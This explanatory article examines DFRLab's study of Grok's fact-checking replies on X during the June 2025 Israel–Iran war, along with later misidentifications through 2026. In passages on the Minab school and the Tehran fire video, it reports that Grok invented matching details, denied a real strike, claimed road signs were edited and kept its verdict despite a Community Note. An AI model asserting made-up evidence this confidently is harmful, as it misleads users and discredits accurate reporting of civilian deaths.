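# The DFRLab study of Grok's fact-checks during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025

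## Grok on X and how DFRLab collected its replies

Grok is the AI chatbot built into the social network X. When users asked it to check posts about the war between Israel and Iran, it gave inaccurate and contradictory answers, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Hundreds of the replies concerned a single AI-generated video of a bombed airport, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

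DFRLab, which studies disinformation, published the study on 24 June 2025, the last day of the fighting that had begun on 13 June. Esteban Ponce de León wrote it with "Ali Chenrose", a pen name that the lab's contributors sometimes use for their safety. The study covers only the first days of the war, before the United States struck Iran.

### Tagging Grok

Grok was developed by xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, and the chatbot's *Terms of Service* (2026) now name SpaceXAI LLC as the company behind it. X users could already use Grok for free when it began to answer in public on 7 March 2025, the date that *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives for its integration into X. A user who writes "@grok" in a reply gets a public answer in the same thread. On the first day, Grok's replies indicated that users could continue the exchange without tagging it again, but when heise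 tested this for *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, Grok did not answer the follow-up.

Sources differ on who could tag Grok at first. DFRLab describes the March release as a free service across the platform, but Mei, Wolfe and colleagues write in *Grok in the Wild* that xAI opened the feature to all users only in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. Data from Bobek and colleagues support the earlier date. In their sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, only 11 to 13 percent of the people asking had verified accounts, which come with a paid subscription, so most were probably not paying. X restricted tagging to subscribers about a year after the release, on 12 March 2026, as far as Pluboard could establish in *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). Landymore reports in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small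 Change That Speaks Volumes* that free users got a notice about paid tiers instead of an answer.

X users ask Grok to check facts, although its makers did not intend it primarily for that. PolitiFact quotes questions such as "is this accurate?" and "is this real?", and "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. Such a post is a verification request, and Grok's answer (true, false, mixed or unable to say) is a verdict. Verdicts are often under 450 characters and arrive quickly. Bobek and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes across all kinds of question, and found that the median reply had 44 views. Because so few people see a typical answer, two people can ask the same question about a viral post a minute apart, receive opposite verdicts and never learn of the disagreement.

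### Fewer fact-checkers, and Community Notes

Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, a report for the news agency AFP, links the rise of chatbot fact-checks to the platforms' shrinking reliance on human fact-checkers. X has no outside fact-checking programme, as Jones (2025) pointed out for Euronews in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot struggled to fact-check Israel-Iran war, report says*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also moving away from outside fact-checkers. Its *Community Notes* describes tests in 16 Latin American countries, where the company aims to end third-party fact-checking if the tests go well.

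X has a system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections. Any contributor X accepts can attach a short note to any post, and other contributors then rate it. Under X's rule, the note appears publicly once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. The system infers points of view from people's rating histories, so a note needs support from raters who usually disagree, however popular it is with one group. X's staff cannot edit the notes, and the company publishes the algorithm and its data.

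The rule is a sensible guard against partisan pile-ons, but it is slow. Bobek and colleagues followed 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, and only 4.9 percent of them received a Community Note. Contributors wrote 8,018 notes, of which 18.8 percent became visible. The median time from a post's publication to its first note was 10 hours, and to its first visible note 21 hours. Users had called on Grok before the note appeared in 85.7 percent of the posts that received a visible note. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) put the number of contributors at roughly 1.3 million in November 2025, with activity about flat over two years. During the first day of a bombing campaign, then, a user who wanted to know whether a clip was real could often get an answer on the platform only from Grok.

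### From 450,000 posts to 130,000

Ponce de León and Chenrose used Meltwater Explore, a social media monitoring tool, to collect Grok's posts on X from 12 to 15 June 2025 in English, Arabic and Spanish. They did not collect the posts of people who tagged Grok. By Meltwater's count, Grok published about 450,000 posts in those four days, but they do not specify whether that number covers every language or only these three. The collection did not include posts in Persian or Hebrew, the main languages of the two countries at war.

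DFRLab then used GPT-4.1, a language model made by OpenAI, to identify the posts about the war. The researchers prompted it to flag direct references to the conflict, such as military strikes or particular incidents, and indirect ones, such as regional tensions, armed groups allied with Iran like Hezbollah and Hamas, and coded language about escalation. It flagged nearly 130,000 posts, or about 29 percent of the total. The criteria were broad enough that a reply about Hamas in Gaza might well be flagged without mentioning Iran. The first of the four days was also before the war started.

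DFRLab turned the posts into text embeddings to see how the languages were distributed. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they appear close together when plotted on a map. On DFRLab's map, the English and Spanish replies form one dense cluster, with the Arabic replies off to one side. More than 80 percent of the posts were in English, roughly ten percent were in Arabic, and a small remainder were in Spanish.

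The English majority in DFRLab's sample mostly reflects the decision to collect only three languages: English, Spanish and Arabic. Counting all languages, Bobek and colleagues found that 48.9 percent of the posts tagging Grok in spring 2025 were in English, and Mei and colleagues found 51 percent that autumn. If only DFRLab's three languages are counted, English rises to about 77 percent in the first sample and 85 percent in the second. DFRLab's figure lies between the two, so it doesn't suggest that the war's audience on X was unusually English-speaking.

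Finally, DFRLab used topic modelling, a family of statistical methods that group texts by shared words or meanings, so researchers can find the main themes without fixing them in advance. The largest theme by far was misinformation and verification, which accounted for nearly 50 percent of the conflict-related posts, which would be roughly 65,000. It included replies where Grok assessed breaking news, discussed fake or recycled videos, or responded to unconfirmed claims. The other themes were Israel's strikes on nuclear and military sites, commanders and scientists; Iran's missiles and drones and how many of them Israel intercepted; casualties; diplomacy; protests and evacuations at home; and the American role.

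Nearly half is much higher than the 17.8 percent that verification requests made up in the sample Bobek and colleagues drew from all subjects. Their figure describes what users wanted, while DFRLab's describes what Grok's replies were about, so the two are not quite the same measure. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people use Grok for checking far more in a war than on an ordinary day.

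### The corpus and the cases

The classifier sorted posts by subject and the topic model grouped them by theme, but neither tested whether Grok's verdicts were correct. DFRLab based its findings about accuracy on a separate reading of Grok's replies in a few threads it selected. It gives counts for two of these cases, with 312 replies about the airport video and just over 170 about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. Together these make about 482 replies, or 0.4 percent of 130,000. For the remaining cases, a second AI-generated video and two accounts that looked like official Iranian ones, DFRLab gives examples but no totals.

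Reading a few threads closely can reveal inconsistency, even without a large sample. If hundreds of people ask about the same video and the answers conflict, some of the answers must be wrong. But this method is a poor way to estimate an error rate. The 312 replies all answer essentially the same question about a fake video that had drawn millions of views, so they don't show how Grok did on the thousands of more mundane requests in the corpus. The study's only percentage of mistaken verdicts is for that video.

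Ponce de León and Chenrose give readers little information for checking the larger numbers. They report no test of GPT-4.1 against human judgement, and they do not name their topic-modelling method or its settings. Other researchers who used a language model to sort Grok's exchanges first tested the model against human judgement. Bobek and colleagues had two research assistants label 500 exchanges and reported a balanced accuracy of about 0.76 for topics, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Mei and colleagues compared their classifier with 100 conversations that two of them had coded by hand, rewrote the prompt when it confused similar categories, and released their code and data.

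The missing test could matter because most of Grok's posts in those four days were not about the war. If the classifier caught every relevant post but also flagged one in twenty of the irrelevant ones, about 17,000 of the 130,000 posts would be irrelevant. The true figure may be much lower, or higher.

DFRLab also does not say how it chose the cases, so readers cannot know whether it passed over threads in which Grok did well. It did include the rumour about the general, where Grok's answers were consistent, which counts against simple cherry-picking. DFRLab archived the posts shown in its screenshots but links to no dataset, so readers can check the quoted examples but not the tallies.

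News coverage tended to conflate the two parts of the study, and DFRLab's own subtitle made this easy by attributing the discovery of Grok's inaccurate and conflicting verifications to "an analysis of over 100,000 posts". AFP likewise attributed the finding that Grok struggled with AI-generated media to the 130,000 posts, which implied that all of them had been assessed. *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, also misidentified who wrote the posts, describing more than 100,000 posts "of users tagging Grok" when DFRLab had collected Grok's replies.

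Jones, at Euronews, correctly attributed the posts to Grok but described them as covering the whole twelve-day war, although DFRLab stopped collecting on 15 June. Jones also wrote that "around a third" of the posts responded to verification requests, while DFRLab's page now gives nearly 50 percent for the misinformation and verification theme. DFRLab may have revised the figure after publication, or Jones may have misread a chart; the page has no correction notice that would settle the question.

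## What Grok said about a fake airport video and three other cases

### The airport video

The 14-second airport video shows several planes from above, in front of a badly damaged terminal, with a location icon labelled "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Atkinson (2025) ran a reverse image search for *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, an article by the Australian news agency AAP, and found that an Instagram account had posted the clip on 27 May 2025, more than two weeks before the war. The account often posts AI-generated material, and its profile includes the phrase "resisting artificial intelligence".

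Other fact-checkers found the same upload. Full Fact, a British organisation, also compared the scene with Ben Gurion, Tel Aviv's airport. The layout does not match, and the video shows skyscrapers close to the runway, whereas Ben Gurion is some distance from the city. Newschecker, an Indian site, ran the clip through two automatic detectors, which rated it 83 and 95 percent likely to be AI-generated.

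The X user who shared the video after Iran's retaliatory strikes insisted that it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. He then tagged Grok himself, and Grok correctly replied in the thread that the video was "likely fabricated". People still kept asking. The post drew more than 6.8 million views, and DFRLab found that users tagged Grok about it 353 times. Grok replied 312 times.

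Grok's replies conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public quoted one reply that said the video "likely shows real damage" and another that said it was "likely not authentic". Grok also gave different locations for the airport. According to Jones, one reply attributed the wreckage to a Houthi missile that hit Ben Gurion on 4 May, and another to Israeli air strikes on Mehrabad airport in Tehran on 13 June. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut or Gaza.

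The Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel group in Yemen, did fire a missile at Israel in early May, and it landed near Ben Gurion's main terminal. (Full Fact dates it to 3 May, a day earlier than Grok did.) Grok's explanation is therefore harder to dismiss than the uploader's. A clip from 27 May cannot show an Iranian strike in June, but it could in principle show damage from a missile three weeks earlier. A checker has to compare the buildings with the real airport to rule that out.

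Grok also described the video as showing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only words on screen were the Arabic for "Tel Aviv". DFRLab considers these invented captions part of the reason Grok named the wrong airport.

### Before and after the Community Note

Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies said the fake video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3 percent accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport.

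Some of the remaining two thirds of the replies may also have been wrong. DFRLab's chart groups replies that contradicted the uploader with those that offered some other explanation, so the share of correct verdicts could be anything up to 66 percent. The text doesn't give the number of replies posted before the note appeared, but it was at most 245 of the 312, because the other 67 cited the note. Thirty-one percent of 245 is 76, so at most about 76 replies told users before the note appeared that the video showed damage to Tel Aviv's airport, or about 83 with the other airports included.

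The percentages also give a rough measure of how inconsistent Grok was. If 34 percent of the early replies accepted the damage as real and 66 percent did not, two replies picked at random would disagree about this about 45 percent of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66), close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

The earliest screenshot of the note that DFRLab found dates from 2:39 PM Eastern time, and Grok began to cite the note at 2:40. The delay may have been longer than a minute, because the note could have appeared some time before the screenshot was taken. DFRLab writes that X does not record exactly when a note appears. But X publishes a history of each note's status, which Bobek and colleagues used to study the timing of notes, so another researcher could probably date this one more closely.

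After that, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some replies still called the footage real. DFRLab reports that accuracy improved, but it gives no error rate for the later replies to compare with the 31 percent.

The improvement is believable, but it does not show that Grok got better at examining video, because the note supplied the answer and Grok repeated it. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the note from other changes that day, such as new press reports or other users' replies in the thread. Still, Grok named the note in 67 replies, and it is hard to see what else could have prompted those.

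A later trial showed a similar effect with published fact-checks. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three of Google's Gemini models about false claims just before it published its articles, and again afterwards. Grok at first treated an AI-generated image of a Jewish charity's ambulances burning as real. Once Full Fact's article was online, Grok corrected itself and referred to the article. But it still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant after Full Fact had debunked it. Written corrections seem to help Grok but don't always change its answer, and in a case from 2026 it also kept to its answer despite a Community Note.

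Most posts never get that help. Bobek and colleagues found that only 2.23 percent of the posts users asked Grok to verify in spring 2025 ever received a visible note. The median question came about six hours after the post, roughly 15 hours before a visible note typically arrived. The airport video was unusual because it got a note while people were still asking about it, so Grok's early replies are a better guide than its later ones to how it answers ordinary requests.

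### The collapsing buildings

A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok told several users that the video appeared to be real, and cited coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. DFRLab says that these reports were accurate but incomplete or changing quickly, and that Grok wrongly concluded from them that because Iran had struck Tel Aviv, a video of such a strike was probably genuine.

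That reasoning is mistaken because news of a strike makes it more likely that real footage exists, but also gives forgers a subject. To tell a real clip from a fake one, a checker needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as an earlier upload or a building that does not stand where the video puts it.

Atkinson describes a fake video of a real missile strike from the same week. The missile hit an apartment building in Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv, and credible outlets reported it. A video then spread that supposedly showed the missile striking the roof. The logo of Veo, Google's video generator, was visible in one corner, though some users cropped it out before sharing. Drone footage from the Israeli broadcaster Kan News showed that the strike had damaged one side of the building and left the roof almost intact. A chatbot that checked only whether a missile had hit a building in Bat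 Yam would have found plenty of confirmation.

Grok's mistake over the collapsing buildings was one of several. Jones reports that Euronews's fact-checkers found three more AI-generated videos that Grok had accepted as real during the war. Grok linked them to attacks on the Arak nuclear plant in Iran, the Israeli port of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute, a research centre in Rehovot, Israel. It also misidentified authentic footage, describing a video of an explosion in Malaysia as an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv on 19 June.

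### Two official-looking accounts

Users also asked Grok who ran the accounts that posted such material. One was @IRIran_Military, which called itself Daily Iran Military. Grok described it in one reply as "the official account of Iran's military" and in another as "not the official Iranian military account". The second description was right, as the label "Commentary account" on the profile indicated.

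The other account was @iraninarabic_ir. Grok called it "not an official Iranian government account" in one reply and "tied to Iran's government" in another. DFRLab treats these replies as inconsistent too, but both can be true, since a government can fund or direct an account without acknowledging it. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the first example, where one reply directly contradicted the other.

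DFRAC's *Not From Tehran*, a later investigation of accounts that pose as Iranian media or military sources, found that X's account details listed @iraninarabic_ir as based in Germany. That makes it less likely to be an official Iranian outlet, although someone in Germany could still be working for the Iranian government.

Both accounts had the blue check marks of paying subscribers, which once meant the platform had verified the owner's identity. DFRLab suggests the marks may have confused users. They may also have misled Grok, though DFRLab does not claim this and its examples do not test it. DFRLab credits the post with the collapsing buildings to "@iraniarabicir", which is probably a misspelling of @iraninarabic_ir. If so, some people were asking Grok about that account while others were asking about the fake video it had posted.

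### The rumour about General Qaani

Grok was far more consistent about Esmail Qaani, the general who commands the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. On 13 June an X user claimed that Qaani was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. The user had posted the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. This time the post got more than four million views, by X's count, and many people asked Grok whether it was true. DFRLab examined over 170 of the answers and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

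That was a reasonable verdict at the time. Iranian state television showed Qaani's photograph among the victims of Israeli air strikes, but on 14 June the authorities had still not confirmed his death, according to Iran International's *IRGC Quds Force chief's death rumors grow* (2025). The New Arab's *Quds Force chief appears at Tehran 'victory' celebrations* (2025) describes a video from an Iranian news agency that reportedly showed him in a crowd in Tehran ten days later, so by then he was evidently neither dead nor hiding in Israel.

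Qaani's appearance in Tehran did not settle whether he worked for Israel. The Jerusalem Post reported that a Persian-language account of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later posted "Qaani is not our spy", but an intelligence service would deny this whether or not it was true. People were still speculating about him in March 2026, when The National (2026) noted how often he had reportedly come close to attending meetings that Israel struck.

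The case counts only modestly in Grok's favour. "Unable to say" is a safe answer to almost any rumour about a secret agent, and a chatbot can give it without investigating anything. A more useful reply would have told people that the author had already published the claim as a joke. DFRLab does not report whether any of Grok's replies did so.

### How a chatbot reaches a verdict on a video

The fact-checkers who exposed the airport video traced it to an earlier copy. Reverse image search can find such copies because it reduces an image's colours, shapes and textures to a digital fingerprint and looks for matches. Chatbots usually seem to search with words instead. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven of them, including Grok, ten press photographs and asked whether each was real and where it came from. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports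 that only 14 of 280 answers correctly gave the place, date and photographer. In most cases the chatbots appeared to describe the picture, search the web for that description and then refine the search.

One of OpenAI's models mistook a photograph of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. A single detail can also mislead a chatbot. A photograph of floods in Valencia showed a "Venice Beach" T-shirt, and since the other clues suggested Europe, Grok identified the location as Venice, Italy. CJR found that such errors compound, because the chatbot bases its next steps on the wrong conclusion.

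This would explain much of what happened with the airport video, but it is an inference rather than a DFRLab finding, since DFRLab studied only Grok's replies. A search for a damaged airport in Tel Aviv would lead to reports about the Houthi missile and would be unlikely to find an Instagram clip with no news story attached. If Grok misread the caption as "Beirut Airport", it would start by searching for the wrong city.

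The question can also affect the answer. Alex Mahadevan, who directs MediaWise, a digital literacy project at the Poynter Institute, explained this in an interview for Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, a fact-check from the 2026 war. He said Grok guesses what an image shows instead of examining it as a human investigator would. Because the guess depends partly on the words of the question, he said, people who ask about the same picture in different languages can get different answers. On this account, asking "is this the Iranian strike on Tel Aviv?" already suggests an answer. Mahadevan also said errors are normal when war footage is blurry, cropped or fast-moving.

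DFRLab found very different replies to similar prompts, so wording probably doesn't explain all the differences. Some of the variation may be due to chance. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

Searching adds more variation. In *X Search*, the documentation for a tool that lets developers' programs search X through Grok, xAI explains that results vary because the model writes its own queries. The model can sort posts by "Top" or "Latest", and during a bombing campaign the latest posts change by the minute. It can also fetch a whole thread, including the replies. Developers can let it view images and videos in the posts it finds, but both settings are off by default. The documentation describes the developers' tool as of October 2026, and the public chatbot of June 2025 may have worked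 differently. DFRLab's study leaves open whether Grok watched the airport video, saw a few still frames, or relied mainly on the text around it.

The rest of a thread can influence Grok too. In July 2025, xAI blamed offensive replies by Grok on instructions that included matching the tone and context of the post being answered. xAI acknowledged that these instructions had led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced in the same thread (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The statement came weeks after DFRLab collected its data, so it is not direct evidence about the airport video. But it suggests Grok could plausibly have answered differently in a thread full of people celebrating the strike than in one full of sceptics.

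These explanations may also explain why the Qaani replies agreed with each other. The rumour was a written claim with no image to misread, and every search would have found no confirmation, however Grok phrased it, whereas Grok could match the airport video to several real events. This too is an inference, and DFRLab's data cannot show how much each cause contributed. To find out, researchers would have to ask Grok the identical question many times with the search results held fixed, then change one thing at a time.

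Watching the video closely might not have been enough either. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested ten general-purpose models on real crisis footage and on fakes that began with the same frames. Larger models remained sensitive to how the researchers phrased the task. On 633 fakes that had fooled all five human reviewers, Google's Gemini reached a balanced accuracy of about 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The airport video was cruder than those fakes, and fact-checkers noticed its glossy textures and the undamaged planes beside a ruined terminal.

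Mahadevan advises people to ask chatbots narrow questions about what is visible, such as "Read any visible text", rather than "Is this real?", which leads the model to guess beyond the image. X users mostly ask the broad question. Even a narrow question might not have helped with the airport video, since its only text was a city's name, which Grok sometimes got wrong.

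## Grok's verdicts on real and fake images after June 2025

Grok kept misjudging war images after June 2025. It had accepted the fake airport video as real, but in many of the later errors it rejected authentic images. A few weeks later, and again in 2026, it told users that real pictures of starving children and a bombed school were old and came from another country.

### Photographs of hunger in Gaza

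On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl begging for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. When an X user asked about the picture, Grok misidentified it as an August 2014 photo of a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group near Mount Sinjar in Iraq, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). Some accounts of the error name Syria instead. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found posts that named either country and attributed the false claim to Grok's replies.

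DW, the German international broadcaster, describes a similar error under a post by US Senator Bernie Sanders. A user asked Grok what year the pictures of a malnourished child and his mother were taken. Grok answered that they were from 2016 and showed a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen. The Associated Press had photographed the two-year-old and his mother at their home in Gaza City on 23 July 2025. The user had not mentioned Yemen or questioned the pictures, so leading wording can't explain the mistake.

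A third photograph shows Mariam Dawwas, a nine-year-old whose weight had fallen from 25 to 9 kilograms, in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. Grok identified her as a Yemeni girl photographed in October 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine write in their AFP report, *Grok, is that Gaza?*, that Grok eventually acknowledged the error but repeated it to people who asked the next day. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told them that explaining a mistake to a chatbot does not change its training. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral and trained partly on AFP articles, also placed the photograph in Yemen.

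These answers led users to accuse Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker, of spreading disinformation for posting the photograph of Mariam. Users also accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation over another picture from Gaza that Grok had said was from Yemen. Both had shared accurate pictures. DW found that many people used Grok's answers to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

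Grok also continued to identify fake images as real. In November 2025, after a stabbing attack on a train at Huntingdon in England, it told a user that an AI-generated picture of a bleeding passenger "appears to be a genuine photo". Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) notes garbled lettering on the uniforms and seats that did not match the real train. Grok defended the picture to a user who said ChatGPT had called it a fake, but later told another user that it was AI-generated.

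### X and Grok when the 2026 war began

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Mentions of Grok on X reached 1.8 million that day, 42 percent above the daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. The count covers every subject, so it doesn't show how many were verification requests. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that by 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict.

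On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". Grok had already given several wrong answers about the war's most contested video.

X's main measure against fakes was a rule that Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced on 3 March. Creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls the rule notably narrow because it applies only to AI-generated war videos posted by people in the payment programme. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out that those people could still share the videos. The rule also did not cover authentic footage with a false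 caption, or anything Grok said about it. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, asked X about Grok's errors and its reliability during conflicts, but X did not respond.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit a girls' elementary school and the pharmacy next to it in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, reports that the missiles were allegedly American and killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guards base.

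A video of crowds outside the ruined building spread on X, and users asked Grok where it came from. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, collected three different answers that Grok gave within about a day. Grok first said the video showed the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report from that year whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowds, the smoke and even a silver car "all match exactly", and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school."

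Grok wrongly told other users that the video came from Kabul, where a branch of the Islamic State group attacked a girls' school in May 2021. In the same reply, it dismissed the news of the strike as coming only from Iranian state media. It correctly told others that the scene was Minab, and in a reply in Spanish it cited current news reports and explained how the Kabul pictures differed.

When users accused Grok of lying, it answered that it was "just updating on verification". But its first answer had given a precise false origin and claimed that details matched. The defence would have been fair if Grok had started from "unable to say", as it did with the rumour about General Qaani. Better evidence was also available early, since the investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy published the building's coordinates on 28 February. Airwars lists the same location.

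It is unclear where the false claims about the video's origin came from. RTÉ, drawing on reporting by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, suggests that posts on X shaped Grok's answers, since some users were already calling the footage propaganda. Grok's answers could also have shaped the posts. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined a viral post that said the video was from Peshawar and found that Grok had made the same connection, but did not establish which came first. Doing so would require comparing the times of the earliest posts with those of Grok's replies.

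Mistakes like these do a different kind of harm from accepting the airport video, which misled those who believed it into thinking Iran had done damage that it had not. People who believed Grok about Minab had a reason to think that a strike that killed more than 150 people had never happened, and that those sharing the evidence were lying. Simply making Grok more suspicious wouldn't fix both problems, because it would probably accept fewer fakes but reject more real recordings.

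### Fires in Tehran and Glasgow

In early March, after Israeli strikes, an authentic video from north-west Tehran showed rows of flames in the drainage channels along a boulevard. Grok said it was old footage of the Skirball Fire, a wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway in 2017. Users attached notes to Grok's reply and posted footage of the real Skirball Fire for comparison, but Grok did not change its answer. Bier then told the chatbot in the thread to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note".

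Grok replied that it had checked again and the clip still matched the California fire. It said the Persian road signs were edited. It accepted that strikes had set oil depots in Tehran alight on 7 March, but denied that the video showed those events, saying no verified report described burning oil in the sewers as seen in the video.

Here Grok inferred that a real video was fake from a lack of matching news, whereas in June 2025 it had inferred that a fake video of collapsing buildings was real from news of a strike on Tel Aviv. Grok had also cited the Community Note under the airport video as evidence that the video was fake, but in the Tehran case a note did not change its verdict, even when an X executive told it to take the note into account.

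On 8 March a fire destroyed a building beside Glasgow Central Station. A verified Turkish-language account posted a video of it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian attack. Grok agreed and said the scene was consistent with reports of missile debris. It later said the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

Grok accepted a false caption on a video of the Glasgow fire and repeatedly told a user that a genuine photograph of the same fire was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the photograph to a street near the station and the video to a clip that the BBC had also used. Grok later apologised for misidentifying the video.

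ChatGPT also got the Glasgow video wrong when Full Fact tested it through OpenAI's developer interface, naming a particular street in Tel Aviv and a date in October 2024. OpenAI objected that the test supplied links to posts instead of the video files. This matters because a chatbot that cannot open the video has little evidence besides the caption.

### One video in two languages

An AI-generated video from the war showed missiles raining on a city and hitting without a sound. When asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War*, the review for which Mahadevan was interviewed, also attributes the difference to the wording of the question, but with only one pair of replies,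 it could be due to chance.

Fact-checkers recorded a number of other errors during the war:

| What the image or video was | What Grok said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Real picture of graves dug for the Minab victims | Jakarta, Indonesia; something else in other replies | ASL19 |
| Real video from Tehran | Italy, because of "Italian tricolor flags" | RTÉ |
| Real video of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza, shared as an Iranian strike on Israel | Recent footage of Tehran | ASL19 |
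| Real video of a fire in Saudi Arabia in 2022 | Tel Aviv under Iranian attack | Full Fact |
| Fake picture of a children's funeral in Iran | A real photograph | Full Fact |
| AI-generated video of people around a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Iran's Supreme Leader | Fabricated in some replies, real in others | ASL19 |
| AI-generated missile inscribed "In memory of Epstein Island victims" | The inscription reads "Death to Israel" | ASL19 |

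The flags are easy to explain because Iran's flag is also green, white and red. The misread inscription resembles the captions Grok invented for the airport video.

### Correct answers and the missing error rate

Fact-checkers publish Grok's mistakes because they are newsworthy, so a list like this gives little indication of how often Grok was wrong. The best evidence in Grok's favour comes from ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counted the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, finding three on 27 February, 147 on the day the war began and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the count had reached 560, in 17 languages.

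Many of these replies concerned Minab. Factnameh had begun tracing footage to the school within hours of the strike, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings, often in correct replies. Nearly two thirds of the 560 mentions came in the first two days of the war, when Grok was also telling other people that the video came from Pakistan or Afghanistan.

ASL19 counted 560 citations but did not score the replies for accuracy. A reply can name a good source and still misreport it, so Grok's error rate could have been very high or very low. On 28 February, Grok cited Factnameh about once for every 12,000 posts that mentioned the chatbot. Most of those posts had nothing to do with Factnameh's work, so the ratio is of little use for estimating how often Grok missed a relevant fact-check.

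No one has published such a rate for the war. The nearest measurement of Grok's public replies comes from that summer's football World Cup. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study by the University of Jaén and the foundation of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, compared 317 replies with Maldita.es's fact-checks and found that about 60 percent were correct. Grok was right in 69 of 72 replies about written claims but in only 121 of 245 about images and videos. This gap is consistent with its replies during the war, which were steady on General Qaani but erratic on the airport. The most common error, found in 81 of the 127 replies that were wrong or partly wrong, was failing to notice that an image or video was altered or AI-generated. However, the sample consisted of hoaxes and other viral items, so it probably included few real recordings that Grok could have rejected.

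Reports on these cases seldom identify the version of Grok involved. xAI had promised major upgrades in July 2025, shortly before the errors about Gaza. Full Fact says it used Grok 4 in the trial it began in February 2026, but it worked through xAI's developer interface and did not request a particular model. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* describes that version as xAI's flagship, with "extremely low hallucination rates", and gives 14 April 2026, six days after the ceasefire, as its release date on Google's platform. Neither source establishes which model was answering on X. The same kinds of error continued after at least some changes to Grok, but the examples can't show whether they became less common.

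### The Trump–Xi dinner photograph

On 24 September 2026 Donald Trump gave a state dinner at the White House for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A picture that spread on X the next morning appeared to show Musk at the table, balancing cutlery on his finger. Someone had made it by altering a photograph by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images. The joke image was plausible because a real video from March 2025 showed Musk doing much the same at another dinner with Trump.

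In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) asked Grok whether the picture was real. Grok said yes, and described Musk holding the cutlery "in a casual, mid-gesture way". When asked again, it said it was sure because the people, clothing and room all matched the documented event, but these details would also match in an altered copy of a real photograph. The useful clues were in the parts someone had changed, such as Musk's hand and the distorted face of Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, across the table.

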